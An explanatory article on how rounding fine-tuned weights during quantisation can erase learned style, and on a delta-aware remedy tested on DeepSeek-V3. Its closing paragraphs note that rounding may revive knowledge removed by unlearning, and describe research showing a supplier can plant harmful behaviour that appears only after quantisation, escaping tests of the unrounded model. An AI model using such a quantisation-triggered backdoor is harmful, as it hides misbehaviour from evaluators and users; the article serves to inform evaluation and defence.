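Rounding removed much of the style learned in fine-tuning but left general ability intact, so a test of general ability alone would have missed the loss of style. Minimising the weight error made that loss worse. For example, if fine-tuning moves a weight from 5.0 to 5.3, rounding to the nearest whole number returns it to 5 and erases the change. Rounding to 6 would preserve the direction of the change but cause an error of 0.7 instead of 0.3.

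The remedy, delta-aware quantisation, compares the fine-tuned weights with their values before fine-tuning. One version tries several scales and keeps the one that preserves the direction of the fine-tuning change, up or down, for the most weights. It needs both sets of weights but no sample inputs. In the experiment it restored the style, although it moved the weights further from their fine-tuned values than ordinary rounding did.

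The choice of model probably exaggerates the problem. DeepSeek-V3's developers released its weights in an 8-bit format, so every weight already lay on a grid before fine-tuning. If rounding uses nearly the same grid, it undoes any edit smaller than half a step, and the 4% chance in the earlier example falls to zero. Minimising the weight error favours scales close to the original ones, which would explain why the style score fell almost to its value before fine-tuning. Models whose original weights don't already lie on a grid should lose less. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of edit.

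Rounding could also partly undo unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. If unlearning changes the weights only slightly, some may round to the same values as before, which could bring back some of the knowledge. Developers checking whether the knowledge is gone should therefore test the rounded model too.

The rounded and unrounded networks can also differ by design. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues showed in *Qu-ANTI-zation* that a supplier can prepare a network so that harmful behaviour appears only after a user rounds the weights, so tests of the unrounded network can miss it.
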